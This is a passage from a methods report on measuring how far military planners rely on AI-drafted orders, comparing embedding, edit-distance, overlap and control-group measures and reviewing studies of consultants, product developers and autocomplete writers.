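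Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found this kind of error in working software. The program was meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed, but it missed all 56 changes in meaning that Frias tried. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left the cosine similarity at 0.96. The scores were least useful for changed quantities and for "must" weakened to "should", and both edits would matter in an order.

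Encoders can detect some reversals. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two best encoders ranked the paraphrase as closer 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test sets had only ten pairs of each kind. Still, the result suggests that before using an encoder to measure reliance, researchers can quickly check it on pairs of orders that differ by one reversed decision.

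Encoders handle numbers worse. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 encoders questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two answers that differed only in the figure, 20% or 5%. The encoders should have placed the right answer closer to the question. They did so 54% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing, and did no better than chance with whole numbers of four digits, as many as in a military start time such as 0400.

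The length of a text also affects its embedding. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 online comments to different lengths. With one encoder, the average cosine between comments rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150 words, although the writers and topics were the same. With a second encoder it rose from 0.452 to 0.612, and with a third it hardly changed. A planner's half-hour outline is short, while the draft and the final order are long, so the order's embedding can be closer to the draft's than the outline's was just because the order is longer. Liu and Shu test for this with a placebo that replaces every text with a random one of about the same length, so any effect that remains in the placebo data is due to length.

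The position of an edit also affects cosine similarity. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, inserted irrelevant text into documents or deleted part of them. Edits at the start lowered the cosine similarity with the original by up to 12.3% more than edits at the end. In an operation order the situation comes first and sustainment comes fourth, so rewriting the supply plan might barely lower the similarity. Comparing the texts paragraph by paragraph, which the fixed five-paragraph format makes easy, would reduce this problem and some of the trouble with length.

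Finally, $w$ doesn't measure sideways movement. If the draft's feint in the south gives the planner the idea of deceiving the enemy with false radio traffic, the plan can change a lot while $w$ stays near 0. Even a $w$ of 1 doesn't mean that the planner adopted the draft, because the final text may also have moved far in other directions. Reports of $w$ should therefore include the sideways distance, $|f - i - w(a - i)|$, which was 3 km on the map.

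### Comparison with a draft the author never saw

Finished orders resemble each other more than they resemble notes written in half an hour, partly because doctrine requires the same headings and stock phrases in all of them. A planner who turns an outline into an order will therefore make it more like the model's draft, even without opening that draft. To find out how much of the resemblance arises this way, researchers can measure how closely the order resembles a draft that the planner didn't see.

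Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, did this in a study of value priorities. Participants wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city. Of the 200 participants, 150 first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything. The researchers then compared each piece of advice with the messages its author had received and with the messages another participant had received from the same model about the same dilemma. In the notation used above, with $a'$ for the unseen text, the measure is

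$$\Delta = \cos(f, a) - \cos(f, a')$$

The average difference was 0.031 for ChatGPT, 0.030 for Claude and 0.023 for Gemini. These differences are small but were consistent enough across participants to rule out chance. Copying doesn't explain them, because the longest run of content words that the advice shared with the messages averaged about one and a half words.

Part of the reason for the small differences is that the unseen messages were so similar to the seen ones. Replies from the same model to different participants had an average cosine of 0.88 to 0.90. Rahman and colleagues therefore also removed the shared content. They averaged the embeddings of other participants' messages to get a common direction $c$, scaled to length 1, and kept only the part of each source at right angles to it:

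$$u = a - (a \cdot c)\,c$$

After rescaling $u$ to length 1, they repeated the comparison, and the differences rose to between 0.066 and 0.099.

In staff work, this control can miss reliance on the model and can also indicate reliance where there was none. Suppose the model recommends the northern crossing site to every planner, and every planner adopts it. Each order then resembles the unseen draft as much as the seen one, so $\Delta$ is 0 even though the site came from the model. If a planner's own prompt steered the model toward the northern site, $\Delta$ will be positive even though the idea was the planner's. Researchers can prevent the second error by writing the prompts themselves and assigning the resulting drafts at random, but preventing the first requires a group that sees no draft.

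Welzel and Vincent had 47 participants write about a short story, with an AI suggestion on one task and without it on another, and scored all the texts for similarity to the suggestion. The average cosine similarity was 0.676 for texts by people who had seen the suggestion and 0.642 for texts by people who hadn't. The difference of 0.034 wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.086). Nearly all the resemblance came from writing about the same story, though the 0.676 could be mistaken for strong influence without the second figure.

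### The cost of a first product

Both the element scores and $w$ require planners to write outlines, which a staff in a hurry won't do unprompted. If each of the nine planners in a plans cell spends half an hour on an outline, the cell loses four and a half person-hours of work, when the whole staff may have one day.

Writing a first product probably also changes how much the planner relies on the draft. A planner who has written down 1st Brigade has thought about the question and may want to defend the answer. Welzel and Vincent's review of earlier work notes that interface features designed to make people think analytically about AI advice have reduced overreliance, but often made the interface less usable or less satisfying. A compulsory outline is likely to have a similar effect, so a study that requires one may find less reliance than occurs in ordinary work. The planner may also paste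 the outline into the prompt. The draft then elaborates the planner's own ideas, and the distance from $i$ to $a$ is no longer a good measure of the model's advice.

An unaided control group avoids all this. Some planners get the draft, others work on the same problem without it, and the control group's average stands in for the missing first answers:

$$\text{group weight} = \frac{\text{mean with draft} - \text{mean without}}{\text{mean of drafts} - \text{mean without}}$$

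Suppose unaided planners estimate 6 hours for a crossing on average, planners with a draft estimate 8, and the drafts give 10. The group weight is then 2/4, or 0.5. The same calculation applies to choices. If 40% of unaided planners and 70% of aided ones pick the northern site, and every draft recommends it, the weight is 30/60, or 0.5.

Writing researchers already collect data of this kind. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people wrote with a positive AI assistant, a critical one or none. The study compares how often each topic appeared in the suggestions, the aided essays and the control group's essays. Writers with the critical assistant gave more space to harms of social media such as addiction and bullying, although the bias of the suggestions carried over imperfectly. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) measures how similar the stories within each randomised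 group are, both in the first full AI draft and in the final submission. It excludes texts of under 200 words so that the embeddings are based on enough text. The group formula could be applied to similarity figures like these.

A group weight doesn't show which planners relied on the draft, or for which plans. Detecting a difference between 40% and 70% with the conventional 80% probability also requires about 40 planners in each group. If whole staffs make the choice together, it requires about 40 staffs in each group, which few armies could spare.

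Partial first answers take less time than full ones. Before opening the draft, the planner spends two minutes writing down the main effort, the crossing site and the start time. Each planner can get a different random selection of questions, so that each commits to only a few answers and the group covers every element. The random selection also makes it possible to measure whether answering first changes the final plans. If the final plans match the draft on 65% of the elements that planners were not asked about and on 50% of those they answered first, asking lowered the match by 15 percentage points.

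Some first answers are already recorded in the commander's initial guidance, the notes from mission analysis or a photograph of the whiteboard. These can be used without extra work for the staff if they are timestamped and nobody had consulted the model before then.

Quick answers are rough, however, and planners would revise many of them anyway. In a laboratory experiment, the first and final estimates are seconds apart, and only the advice comes between them. In a headquarters, they may be ten hours apart, during which the engineers report on the riverbank and the enemy moves. Having a few planners answer the same questions and then work without a draft would show how far plans move towards the model's answers without its influence. If these planners' average weight of advice, calculated against the draft they never saw, is 0.15, and the average for planners who did see it is 0.40, only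 the difference of 0.25 is evidence of reliance.

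## Edit distance and text overlap between draft and final product

Text measures compare the model's draft with the final product to measure draft survival, meaning how much of the draft remains in the final product. They don't require a first product, and a staff has both texts if somebody saves the chat. Software does the counting, so nobody has to write an outline or code decision elements.

Survival can be high when a planner has overruled the model and low when the planner has accepted everything. An invented paragraph from the river crossing shows how:

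> The main effort crosses north of town at 0400 with 2nd Brigade leading. One battalion stays in reserve behind the quarry. Engineers build two bridges.

This draft has 25 words and six decision elements: the crossing site, the start time, the leading brigade, the size of the reserve, its location and the number of bridges. One planner changes "north" to "south" and leaves the rest alone. Another planner rewrites the paragraph:

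> 2nd Brigade leads our main effort over the river on the town's northern side from 0400. A single battalion waits uncommitted past the quarry. Sappers erect a pair of bridges.

The version with one word changed keeps five of the draft's six decisions but moves the main effort to the other side of town, while the reworded version keeps all six. A measure of how far each planner followed the model's judgement should therefore place the reworded version closer to the draft.

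### Levenshtein distance

Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Counted in words, the distance from "cross north of town" to "cross just south of town" is two, because "just" is inserted and "south" replaces "north". The standard method fills in a table whose rows follow the words of the draft and whose columns follow the words of the final text. Each cell holds the fewest edits that turn the draft up to that row into the final text up to that column.

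| | (nothing) | cross | just | south | of | town |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| cross | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| north | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| of | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| town | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The top row counts insertions and the first column counts deletions. Every other cell is the smallest of three numbers:

- the cell above plus 1, for deleting a draft word
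- the cell to the left plus 1, for inserting a new word
- the cell diagonally up and to the left, plus 0 if the two words match and 1 if they don't

The bottom right cell gives the answer, which is 2: insert "just" and substitute "south" for "north".

A raw count means little without the length of the text, so researchers usually normalise it:

$$\text{normalised distance} = \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

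The version with a one-word change is 1 edit from the draft, which gives 1/25 = 4%. The reworded version is 30 words long and 25 edits from the draft, which gives 25/30 = 83%. The measure therefore ranks the two planners in the wrong order.

Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, use this normalised word count, which they call the edit ratio. They prompted language models to change 30%, 50% or 70% of a text, but analysed the ratio measured in the output because the prompt doesn't guarantee how much a model will change. Telling officers to "edit lightly" in an exercise likewise doesn't guarantee how much they will change.

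Edit distance can also be counted in characters. Changing "north" to "south" is 2 character edits, while changing "stays" to "remains" is 5, so a harmless synonym scores higher than a change that moves the main effort. Counted in words, each change is 1 edit. Character counts make it easier to tell a corrected typing error from a new word, while word counts keep long words from dominating the result.

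A common variant, Damerau–Levenshtein distance, counts a swap of two neighbouring symbols as one edit. A start time that changes from 0450 to 0540 is then 1 character edit away instead of 2, although the attack starts 50 minutes later. (Some software uses a restricted version that never edits the same stretch twice, which can give a higher number.)

### Moved sentences

Staffs also move text around. Suppose a third planner changes no words but puts the draft's first sentence last. Levenshtein distance has no edit for moving a sentence, so the shortest way to match the new version is to delete the other 12 words and insert them again in front. That takes 24 edits, or 96%, so this version scores as further from the draft than the reworded one. Allowing swaps of neighbouring words doesn't help, because the sentence has moved past 12 words.

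Translation edit rate, a measure from machine translation, adds the missing edit. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, define it as

$$\text{translation edit rate} = \frac{\text{insertions} + \text{deletions} + \text{substitutions} + \text{shifts}}{\text{average number of words in the reference texts}}$$

Here the reference text is the final product. A shift moves a run of words of any length over any distance and counts as one edit, so the reordered paragraph scores 1/25 = 4%. Finding the best set of shifts takes too long in general, so the program repeatedly picks the shift that most reduces the number of other edits. The shifted words have to match their destination exactly, so if a planner moves a paragraph and also edits it, the unchanged pieces count as separate shifts.

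The longest common subsequence is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. ROUGE-L, a common score for machine-written summaries, is based on it. The one-word version shares 24 of the draft's 25 words in order, and the reworded version shares 7 ("main effort", "0400", "battalion", "the quarry", "bridges"). The reordered version shares only 13, because the subsequence can't include both the moved sentence and the words it moved past.

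Counting shared word sequences mostly avoids this problem. Broder's *On the resemblance and containment of documents* collects every run of w consecutive words, called a shingle, from each text and compares the two collections. The 25-word draft has 23 three-word runs, starting with "the main effort" and "main effort crosses". Changing "north" changes the 3 runs that contain it, so 20 of 23 remain, or 87%. Moving the first sentence removes only the 2 runs that crossed its boundary with the next one. None of the 23 runs appear in the reworded version.

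The overlap depends on the run length, w. With single words, 11 of the draft's 25 words remain after the rewording, including "2nd Brigade", "main effort", "0400" and "quarry", which express much of the plan. But matching single words doesn't measure order. Longer runs are more sensitive to order and also to small edits, since one changed word can eliminate up to w of them. With seven-word runs, the version with one word changed keeps 14 of the draft's 19 runs, or 74%.

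Compression offers another way to handle moved text. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, use the principle behind zip files, which store a repeated passage as a pointer to its earlier occurrence. The algorithm, Lempel-Ziv-77, reads a text from left to right and cuts it into phrases, each of which is the longest stretch that has already occurred, or a single new symbol. The distance is the number of phrases that the final text adds when it follows the draft:

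$$d(\text{draft} \to \text{final}) = LZ(\text{draft} \mid \text{final}) - LZ(\text{draft})$$

Here $LZ$ is the number of phrases and the bar is a marker between the two texts. If we treat each word as a symbol and ignore the marker, the version with the one-word change adds 3 phrases: everything before "south", then "south", then everything after it. The reordered version adds 2, one for each block. The reworded version adds 27.

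| | One-word version | Reworded version | Reordered version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word-level edits | 1 | 25 | 24 |
| Normalised distance | 4% | 83% | 96% |
| Translation edit rate | 4% | 80% | 4% |
| Draft words in longest common subsequence | 96% | 28% | 52% |
| Three-word runs surviving | 87% | 0% | 91% |
| Phrases added | 3 | 27 | 2 |
| Decision elements kept | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

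The measures disagree about the reordered version, but every text measure puts the one-word version closer to the draft than the reworded version. Only the count of decision elements reverses that order. Unless the crossing site gets extra weight, even that count seems to understate the one-word change, scoring the plan 5 of 6 although it attacks on the wrong side of town.

Ignoring moves can also hide a change to the plan. If "2nd Brigade crosses first and 3rd Brigade follows" becomes "3rd Brigade crosses first and 2nd Brigade follows", the words are the same but the brigades cross in the opposite order.

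### Evidence on editing effort

The best evidence for these measures concerns the work of editing. Devatine and Abraham had a language model answer 200 French accounting questions and gave the answers to four people with accounting experience. Each person edited all 200, with an expert's answer at hand, while software recorded the time. Devatine and Abraham also used an older dataset in which five professional translators corrected 1,047 machine-translated segments, with records of time and keystrokes.

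The table gives the correlation of each measure with effort, ignoring the sign, so 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. The ranges are across the five translators.

| | Accounting: time | Accounting: time, expert's answer added to draft | Translation: keystrokes | Translation: time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compression distance | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.82–0.89 | 0.55–0.73 |
| Levenshtein distance | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.82–0.91 | 0.55–0.73 |
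| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.26–0.36 |
| Translation edit rate | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.35–0.56 | 0.26–0.38 |

Compression distance does best on the accounting answers, especially when the source text includes the expert's answer, probably because editors pasted from it. A pasted passage adds only a few phrases to the compression distance, but it adds every character to the Levenshtein distance. Staff officers also paste from the intelligence annex or higher headquarters' order, so an analyst estimating effort should include those documents in the source text along with the draft.

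Compression distance has no clear advantage for the translators, whose software didn't support moving blocks of text. In a separate test, Levenshtein distance predicted their editing time slightly better than compression distance did. Translation edit rate does poorly throughout, but it is a share of the text's length, whereas compression distance is a count. Long answers take longer to edit, so the comparison favours counts.

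None of this shows that edit distance and text overlap measure reliance on the model's judgement. A planner who spends twenty minutes checking the draft's 0400 start time against the engineers' schedule and then keeps it has an edit distance of 0, the same as a planner who keeps it without checking.

A large distance doesn't show that the draft was bad, either. Snover and colleagues had people correct machine translations until they were fluent and accurate, then counted the edits. The edit rate was 33.5%, compared with 49.6% when the machine translations were measured against translations that people had written independently. But the correctors were trained to keep the number of edits low. Snover and colleagues say that correctors without a reason to minimize edits would do whatever was easiest, such as copying in a ready-made translation, and the rate would be much higher. An officer may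 likewise replace a usable paragraph with one from an old order on file.

### Survival and provenance

"How much of the draft survived?" and "how much of the final product came from the draft?" are different questions. Broder's measure of containment can answer both, because it divides the number of shared runs by the number in only one of the texts:

$$\text{survival} = \frac{\text{runs in both texts}}{\text{runs in the draft}} \qquad \text{provenance} = \frac{\text{runs in both texts}}{\text{runs in the final product}}$$

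Suppose the version with the one-word edit becomes part of a 500-word order, and none of the order's other text comes from the model. Of the draft's 23 three-word runs, 20 appear in the order, so survival is 20/23, or 87%. The order has 498 three-word runs, so provenance is 20/498, or 4%.

Suppose a model writes a 2,000-word order, and the staff issues one 100-word paragraph of it unchanged as a fragmentary order and discards the rest. Survival is 98/1,998, or about 5%, and provenance is 100%.

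Neither normalised edit distance nor resemblance, Broder's symmetric measure, can distinguish an order that a staff wrote almost entirely itself from one that came entirely from the model. Normalised edit distance is about 95% in both cases. Resemblance, which divides the number of runs of words shared by the two texts by the number of distinct runs in either, is 4% in one case and 5% in the other.

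The general who has to sign the final product needs to know its provenance, preferably paragraph by paragraph. Someone deciding whether the drafting tool is worth paying for may care more about survival. "Retainment", a score that researchers have used with consultants, is based on the same idea. But survival depends heavily on how much the model writes. If it drafts three courses of action of equal length and the staff copies one of them word for word, survival is about a third.

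### Which response counts as the draft

A planner who talks to a model for half an hour gets many responses, and the analyst has to choose which of them to compare with the final product. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, faced this problem with 21 people who wrote short opinion pieces on remote work with a chatbot's help. Tabach's overlap score compares the submission $S$ with each of the chatbot's messages $A$ in three ways:

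- the share of the submission's three-word runs that also occur in the message
- the longest identical run of characters, divided by the length of the submission
- $2M/(|S| + |A|)$, where $M$ is the total length of the matching stretches and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the lengths of the two texts

The score is the largest of the three numbers for whichever message gives the highest value. (Tabach included the third number to catch reshuffled text, but the usual Python routine for it matches stretches only in order. It would return about a half for the reordered paragraph, and the three-word runs would rescue the score.)

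The median score was 0.978 among writers who had not been warned about AI detection and 0.953 among those who had. Of the 41 pieces, 35 scored above 0.6 and the other six scored at or near 0. Most people pasted in at least one response with few changes.

As Tabach points out, a writer who pastes the first response gets the same score as one who spends ten minutes asking for changes before pasting. Suppose the model's first response in the river crossing example recommends the northern site. The planner types "no, go south", the model changes the word, and the planner pastes the second response. The order matches that response exactly, so it scores 1.0, although the planner overruled the model on the most important choice. The same order differs from the first response by one edit.

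Comparing the final product with only the most similar response can also underestimate copying. If a planner builds a 300-word order from 100 words of each of three 300-word responses, the score is only about a third, even though the planner wrote none of the order. Pooling all the responses fixes this, but a pool of twenty responses makes accidental matches more likely and includes suggestions the planner rejected.

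The first response is the best record of what the model proposed before the planner steered it, while the pool is better for tracing copied wording. In both cases, the analyst should remove any text the planner typed or pasted into the prompts. When a planner asks the model to polish an outline, the response repeats much of that outline, which would otherwise count as the model's text.

### Template text

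The headings and stock phrases in every order inflate overlap. Suppose the draft and the reworded version both start with the same 17 words of headings: "Execution. Commander's Intent. Concept of Operations. Scheme of Movement and Maneuver. Tasks to Subordinate Units. Coordinating Instructions." The draft now has 40 three-word runs, and the 15 inside the headings also appear in the reworded version. Survival rises from 0% to 38%, and normalised edit distance falls from 83% to 53%, although the planner has kept no more of the model's own text.

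The simplest remedy is to delete the text of the unit's blank order form from both documents before counting overlap. The analyst should also delete passages from the higher headquarters' order, since the model and the staff may both have copied the mission statement from it.

A list of this kind will miss stock phrases that aren't on the form. In *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, Broder, Glassman and colleagues compared 30 million web documents and filtered out common text by ignoring any run of words that occurred in more than 1,000 of them. Nearly all the most common runs were machine-generated, and some made pages with little else in common look similar. A division with 200 old orders on file could likewise ignore any run that occurs in more than 20 of them.

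The threshold needs to be chosen carefully, because stock phrases can also express decisions. "2nd Brigade is the main effort" may appear in dozens of old orders, and a frequency filter would delete it from the comparison along with the headings. It is safer to apply the filter only for the text measure and to score decision elements on the complete documents.

Neither method removes the overlap that arises because any competent staff would write some of the same things about this particular river. Estimating that overlap requires either the comparison with a draft the staff never saw or a baseline from staff working without the model.

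### Edits that change the meaning

Editors often reword much of a draft rather than change single words. In *Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024), 25 experienced editors corrected 2,187 responses from ten language models. The guidelines recommended changing 20% to 40% of each text, but the editors changed 70% on average, and some reported that rewriting a whole section could work better than repairing it. Artemova and colleagues report that the core content stayed the same even at high edit percentages.

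In one case a model listed the colours of the electronic game Simon as red, blue, orange and green. The editor corrected "orange" to "yellow", reworded the sentence and added another on how to play. Most of the measured change came from the rewording and the added sentence, so a high edit percentage isn't evidence that an editor disagreed with the model. The 70% figure may also count some moved text as changed, since it comes from the Python library whose matching depends on order.

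Beemo leaves out responses that needed no edits or too many, because its editors could skip both. A military staff can't skip paragraphs that need heavy editing, and the share of paragraphs it accepts unchanged may be the most important measure of its reliance on the drafts.

BERTScore compares embeddings of individual words and so gives credit for synonyms, but it is of limited help. The average similarity was 0.83 between a response and its edited version, and 0.72 between a response and an answer that a person had written independently to the same prompt, so most of the 0.83 comes from the two texts answering the same question.

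In *From Model-centered to Human-Centered*, Ma, Qing and colleagues (2024) measure revision distance by asking GPT-4 to list the revisions that would make a draft match a target text, then counting them. Each entry has a label, such as "reorder" or "simplify", and an explanation. In their example, two texts describe the same two research methods in opposite order. The texts score 100 out of 100 on ROUGE for both single words and word pairs, and 99 on BERTScore, but GPT-4 lists the reordering as a revision.

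Ma and colleagues also tested the method without a target text, on 41 writing tasks that each had a preferred and a rejected response. GPT-4 proposed fewer revisions to the preferred response in 76% of the tasks. This is some evidence that the number of proposed revisions reflects quality, but the sample is small and nobody edited a draft in the test.

A count of revisions gives each one the same weight, which is a serious problem for orders. Changing "north" to "south" counts as one revision, and correcting a comma might too. In one of the paper's examples, a single "simplify" entry replaces a passage of several sentences with one sentence. The same reworded paragraph could receive a count of 0, 3 or 10, depending on whether the prompt tells GPT-4 to report wording changes and how finely it divides them.

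The labels are more useful than the total. An analyst could ask the model to label each revision as a change of wording, order or decision, and then count only the changes of decision. The count should be 1 for the one-word version and 0 for the reworded one. This is automated coding of decision elements, so it needs the same check of agreement with human coders.

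## How much of a draft professionals keep

Two companies have let researchers compare what a language model wrote for their employees with what the employees then submitted. A third experiment did the same with people writing short pieces online. In all three, software recorded the model's text, so the researchers didn't have to rely on participants to remember how much they had copied. One person or a pair wrote each piece, and no colleague revised it afterwards. The figures therefore correspond to the start of staff work, when a planner turns a draft into something to show the rest of the cell.

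### Consultants and GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Of these, 385 played product developers at a shoe company. They had 90 minutes to answer 18 questions, ranging from listing ten ideas for a new shoe to writing a press release. A third of this group worked without AI, a third had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write prompts. The experiment used the version of GPT-4 available in late April 2023, so the figures are old for this field.

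The consultants could ask GPT-4 for anything in any order, which made it impossible to match each response to a question. Dell'Acqua and colleagues instead compared each answer with every response that the consultant had received and used the closest one. Their score, retainment, is based on the restricted form of Damerau–Levenshtein distance, counted in characters:

$$\text{retainment}(a) = 1 - \frac{RDL(a, r^*)}{\max\{\text{length}(a), \text{length}(r^*)\}}$$

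Here $a$ is the answer, $r^*$ is the most similar response and $RDL$ is the number of edits between them. An exact copy scores 1, and an answer in which every character differs scores 0. Changing "north" to "south" in the 150-character draft paragraph on the river crossing takes 2 edits, so retainment is 0.99 even though the attack moves to the other side of town.

Averaged over all of a consultant's answers, the most common value was about 0.87. In the river-crossing paragraph that would allow roughly 20 character edits. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that changing a few words is enough to produce such a value, and they describe the consultants as essentially copying and pasting. (0.87 is the peak of the distribution. The mean is presumably lower, because scores can't go above 1 but can fall a long way below 0.87.)

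An answer written without any AI wouldn't score 0, since two English texts of similar length share many letters and spaces in the same order. Scoring the control group's answers against GPT-4's responses would measure this floor, but the working paper doesn't include that comparison. The floor is surely far below 0.87, so it doesn't undermine the main finding. It matters more for low scores, where a consultant who wrote everything could appear to have kept a fifth of the draft.

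High retainment could mean that consultants relied on GPT-4 instead of their own judgement, or that they asked for one improvement after another and copied only the final version. Dell'Acqua and colleagues warn against assuming the first, and their analysis can't separate the two. Retainment was even higher among consultants who had received the introduction to prompting, possibly because the training taught them to get better responses or because it made them trust GPT-4 more. The analysis can't separate these explanations either.

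In the other half of the experiment, which used a business case, one consultant worked out which of a clothing company's three brands the chief executive should invest in, then gave GPT-4 the recommendation and supporting facts and asked for a memo. The memo would score high on a measure of copied text, although the recommendation was the consultant's own.

There is also some evidence that consultants kept ideas from GPT-4 as well as wording. Dell'Acqua and colleagues used embeddings to measure how similar different people's ideas were on the question that asked for ten shoe ideas. Ideas from consultants with GPT-4 were more alike than ideas from consultants without it, and ideas from 100 sessions in which GPT-4 answered alone were the most alike. The consultants apparently took a good deal of content from the model but also contributed something through their prompts or edits. Common phrasing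 may account for part of the similarity.

### Whether keeping more improved the answers

Consultants who kept more of GPT-4's text got better grades. The fitted line, on a scale from 1 to 10, is

$$\text{predicted grade} = 7.55 + 1.21 \times \text{retainment}$$

Increasing retainment from 0.50 to 0.87 therefore adds about 0.45 points. Dell'Acqua and colleagues think closer study is needed to determine how much people should intervene in creative and writing tasks of this kind, although they say a cursory reading would be that people should intervene as little as possible.

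The slope is weaker evidence than it looks, because the grader was probably GPT-4. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 grade the answers, but they don't specify which grades they used in their retainment analysis. Human graders gave an average of 4.1 to consultants without AI and 5.7 to 5.8 to those with it. GPT-4's averages were 7.2 without AI and 8.4 to 8.6 with it. The fitted line predicts a grade of 8.6 for a consultant with a retainment of 0.87, which is in line with GPT-4's grades and far above the human ones. If the grades were GPT-4's, the analysis found that GPT-4 gave higher grades to answers closer to its own text, and a preference for its own style could explain some or all of the slope.

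Even with human graders, the correlation wouldn't show that editing made answers worse. Consultants who received an excellent response had little reason to change it, while those who received a poor one had to work on it and might still have ended up with a mediocre answer. Because consultants were randomly assigned to GPT-4 or no AI, the experiment does show that access to the model raised human grades on this task, but the amount of text they kept wasn't randomized.

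The 2026 journal version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* and its online appendix both omit the retainment analysis, so the 2023 working paper is the only source for the 0.87 and the slope. The journal version adds new human grades, including grades from shoe design experts for all 18 questions. Anyone with access to the data could use these grades to check whether the slope depends on using GPT-4 as the grader.

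### Product developers at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026) reports an experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, 776 of whom provided complete data. In one-day remote workshops between May and July 2024, participants developed products, packaging or marketing for their own business units. They worked alone or in pairs of one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Roughly half had a tool built on GPT-4, with an hour of training. The best proposals would go to the unit's leaders, which gave participants a reason to take the task seriously.

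The experiment measured copying by the sentence:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{submitted sentences at least 90\% similar to the AI's}}{\text{all submitted sentences}}$$

The count excludes sentences from participants' initial prompts, so text that the model merely repeated doesn't count as the model's. Despite its name, the measure is the share of a submission that came from the model. The paper describes many participants as retaining more than 75% of the AI's content, but that is a percentage of the submission, so a pair that copied two sentences from a long response and wrote nothing else would score 100%.

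Many submissions scored above 75%, and a smaller but noticeable group scored zero. An average would therefore describe few participants. Mean weight of advice has the same problem when some judges ignore the advice and others adopt it. Individuals and pairs showed the same pattern, so having a colleague on the call evidently didn't stop people from copying.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* interprets zero retention as a sign that participants used the AI to brainstorm or check their work. If that is right, a participant with zero retention may still have relied on the AI, for example by taking the central idea from it and writing it up alone.

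Participants who kept at least some AI text had sent an average of 18.7 prompts, and those whose submissions consisted entirely of AI text had sent 23.9, so high retention didn't mean that people had pasted in the first response. The counts don't show what the prompts contained, which could have been objections or requests for more detail.

The tool also made submissions much longer, which affects retention. Individuals without AI submitted 381 words on average, and those with AI submitted about 505 more. A participant who wrote 381 words and pasted in 505 from the tool would have a retention of about 57%, despite having written as much as the average participant without AI.

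Comparing the groups gives better evidence that the AI influenced what people proposed. Without AI, research and development staff tended to propose technical solutions, and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. Among individuals with AI, that difference disappeared. Retention can't show this influence because it doesn't include a comparison with work done without AI.

Retention also misses the most important choice in the task. Participants came up with five ideas, then picked one to develop, which resembles a staff choosing between courses of action. Pairs without AI picked the best of their five ideas about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% for participants with AI, who may not have asked the AI to help them choose. Retention depends only on the sentences in the final submission, so it can't show who picked the idea.

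Participants with AI were 9.2 percentage points less likely than the control group to expect their solution to rank in the top 10%, although their solutions were better on average. Confidence in the result therefore does not explain why they copied. Staff officers may likewise keep much of a model's text without having much confidence in the product.

### Short essays with autocomplete

Autocomplete works differently, because the writer has to start the text and the AI supplies a few words at a time. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, with 149 online participants from India and the United States. Each wrote two pieces of at least 50 words, such as a description of a favourite food or a request to a boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time in grey text, and participants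 pressed Tab to accept them.

Gao and colleagues define reliance as the share of characters in the final text that the AI suggested. They used the longest common subsequence to measure how much of a suggestion remained after a participant edited it. Participants in the baseline group took 36.4% of their text from the AI on average.

Other participants saw a chart of GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, presented as the AI's values. One group saw the chart before writing and answered the same questions only afterwards. The AI's share of their text was 23.8%, about a third lower than in the baseline group. The share also fell in two groups that answered the questions before seeing the chart, but not by enough to rule out chance. The statistical test for the main result seems to count each participant's two essays as independent, so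 the evidence for that result is somewhat weaker than reported.

The suggestions were no worse when participants saw the chart, and most had nothing to do with the values on it. A reminder that the AI might have a point of view was apparently enough to make people write more of the text themselves. A warning label on an army's drafting tool might lower draft survival in the same way, without making officers any better at spotting a bad recommendation.

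The baseline group accepted only 8.7% of the suggestions it saw, although more than a third of its text came from the AI. The software fetched a new suggestion every half second, so a participant could ignore most of them and still accept enough for a third of a short essay. The acceptance rate and the AI's share of the text can also move in opposite directions. Americans who saw the chart and answered the questions only after writing accepted a 26% larger share of suggestions than Americans in the baseline group, but the AI's share of their text was 48% smaller because they wrote more themselves.

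Nationality affected the AI's share more than the chart did. In the baseline group, it was 51% for Indian participants and 22% for Americans. If officers in a multinational headquarters differ as much, an average for the whole staff will depend heavily on who is drafting.

The leave request is the task closest to office writing. Participants kept it vague whatever they had seen beforehand, and only 16% of the requests gave a specific reason. Seeing the chart led people to add personal detail when they wrote about food or holidays, where they had stories to tell. A sustainment paragraph leaves less room for such detail, so the fall from 36% to 24% may not apply to staff products.

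### Comparing the rates

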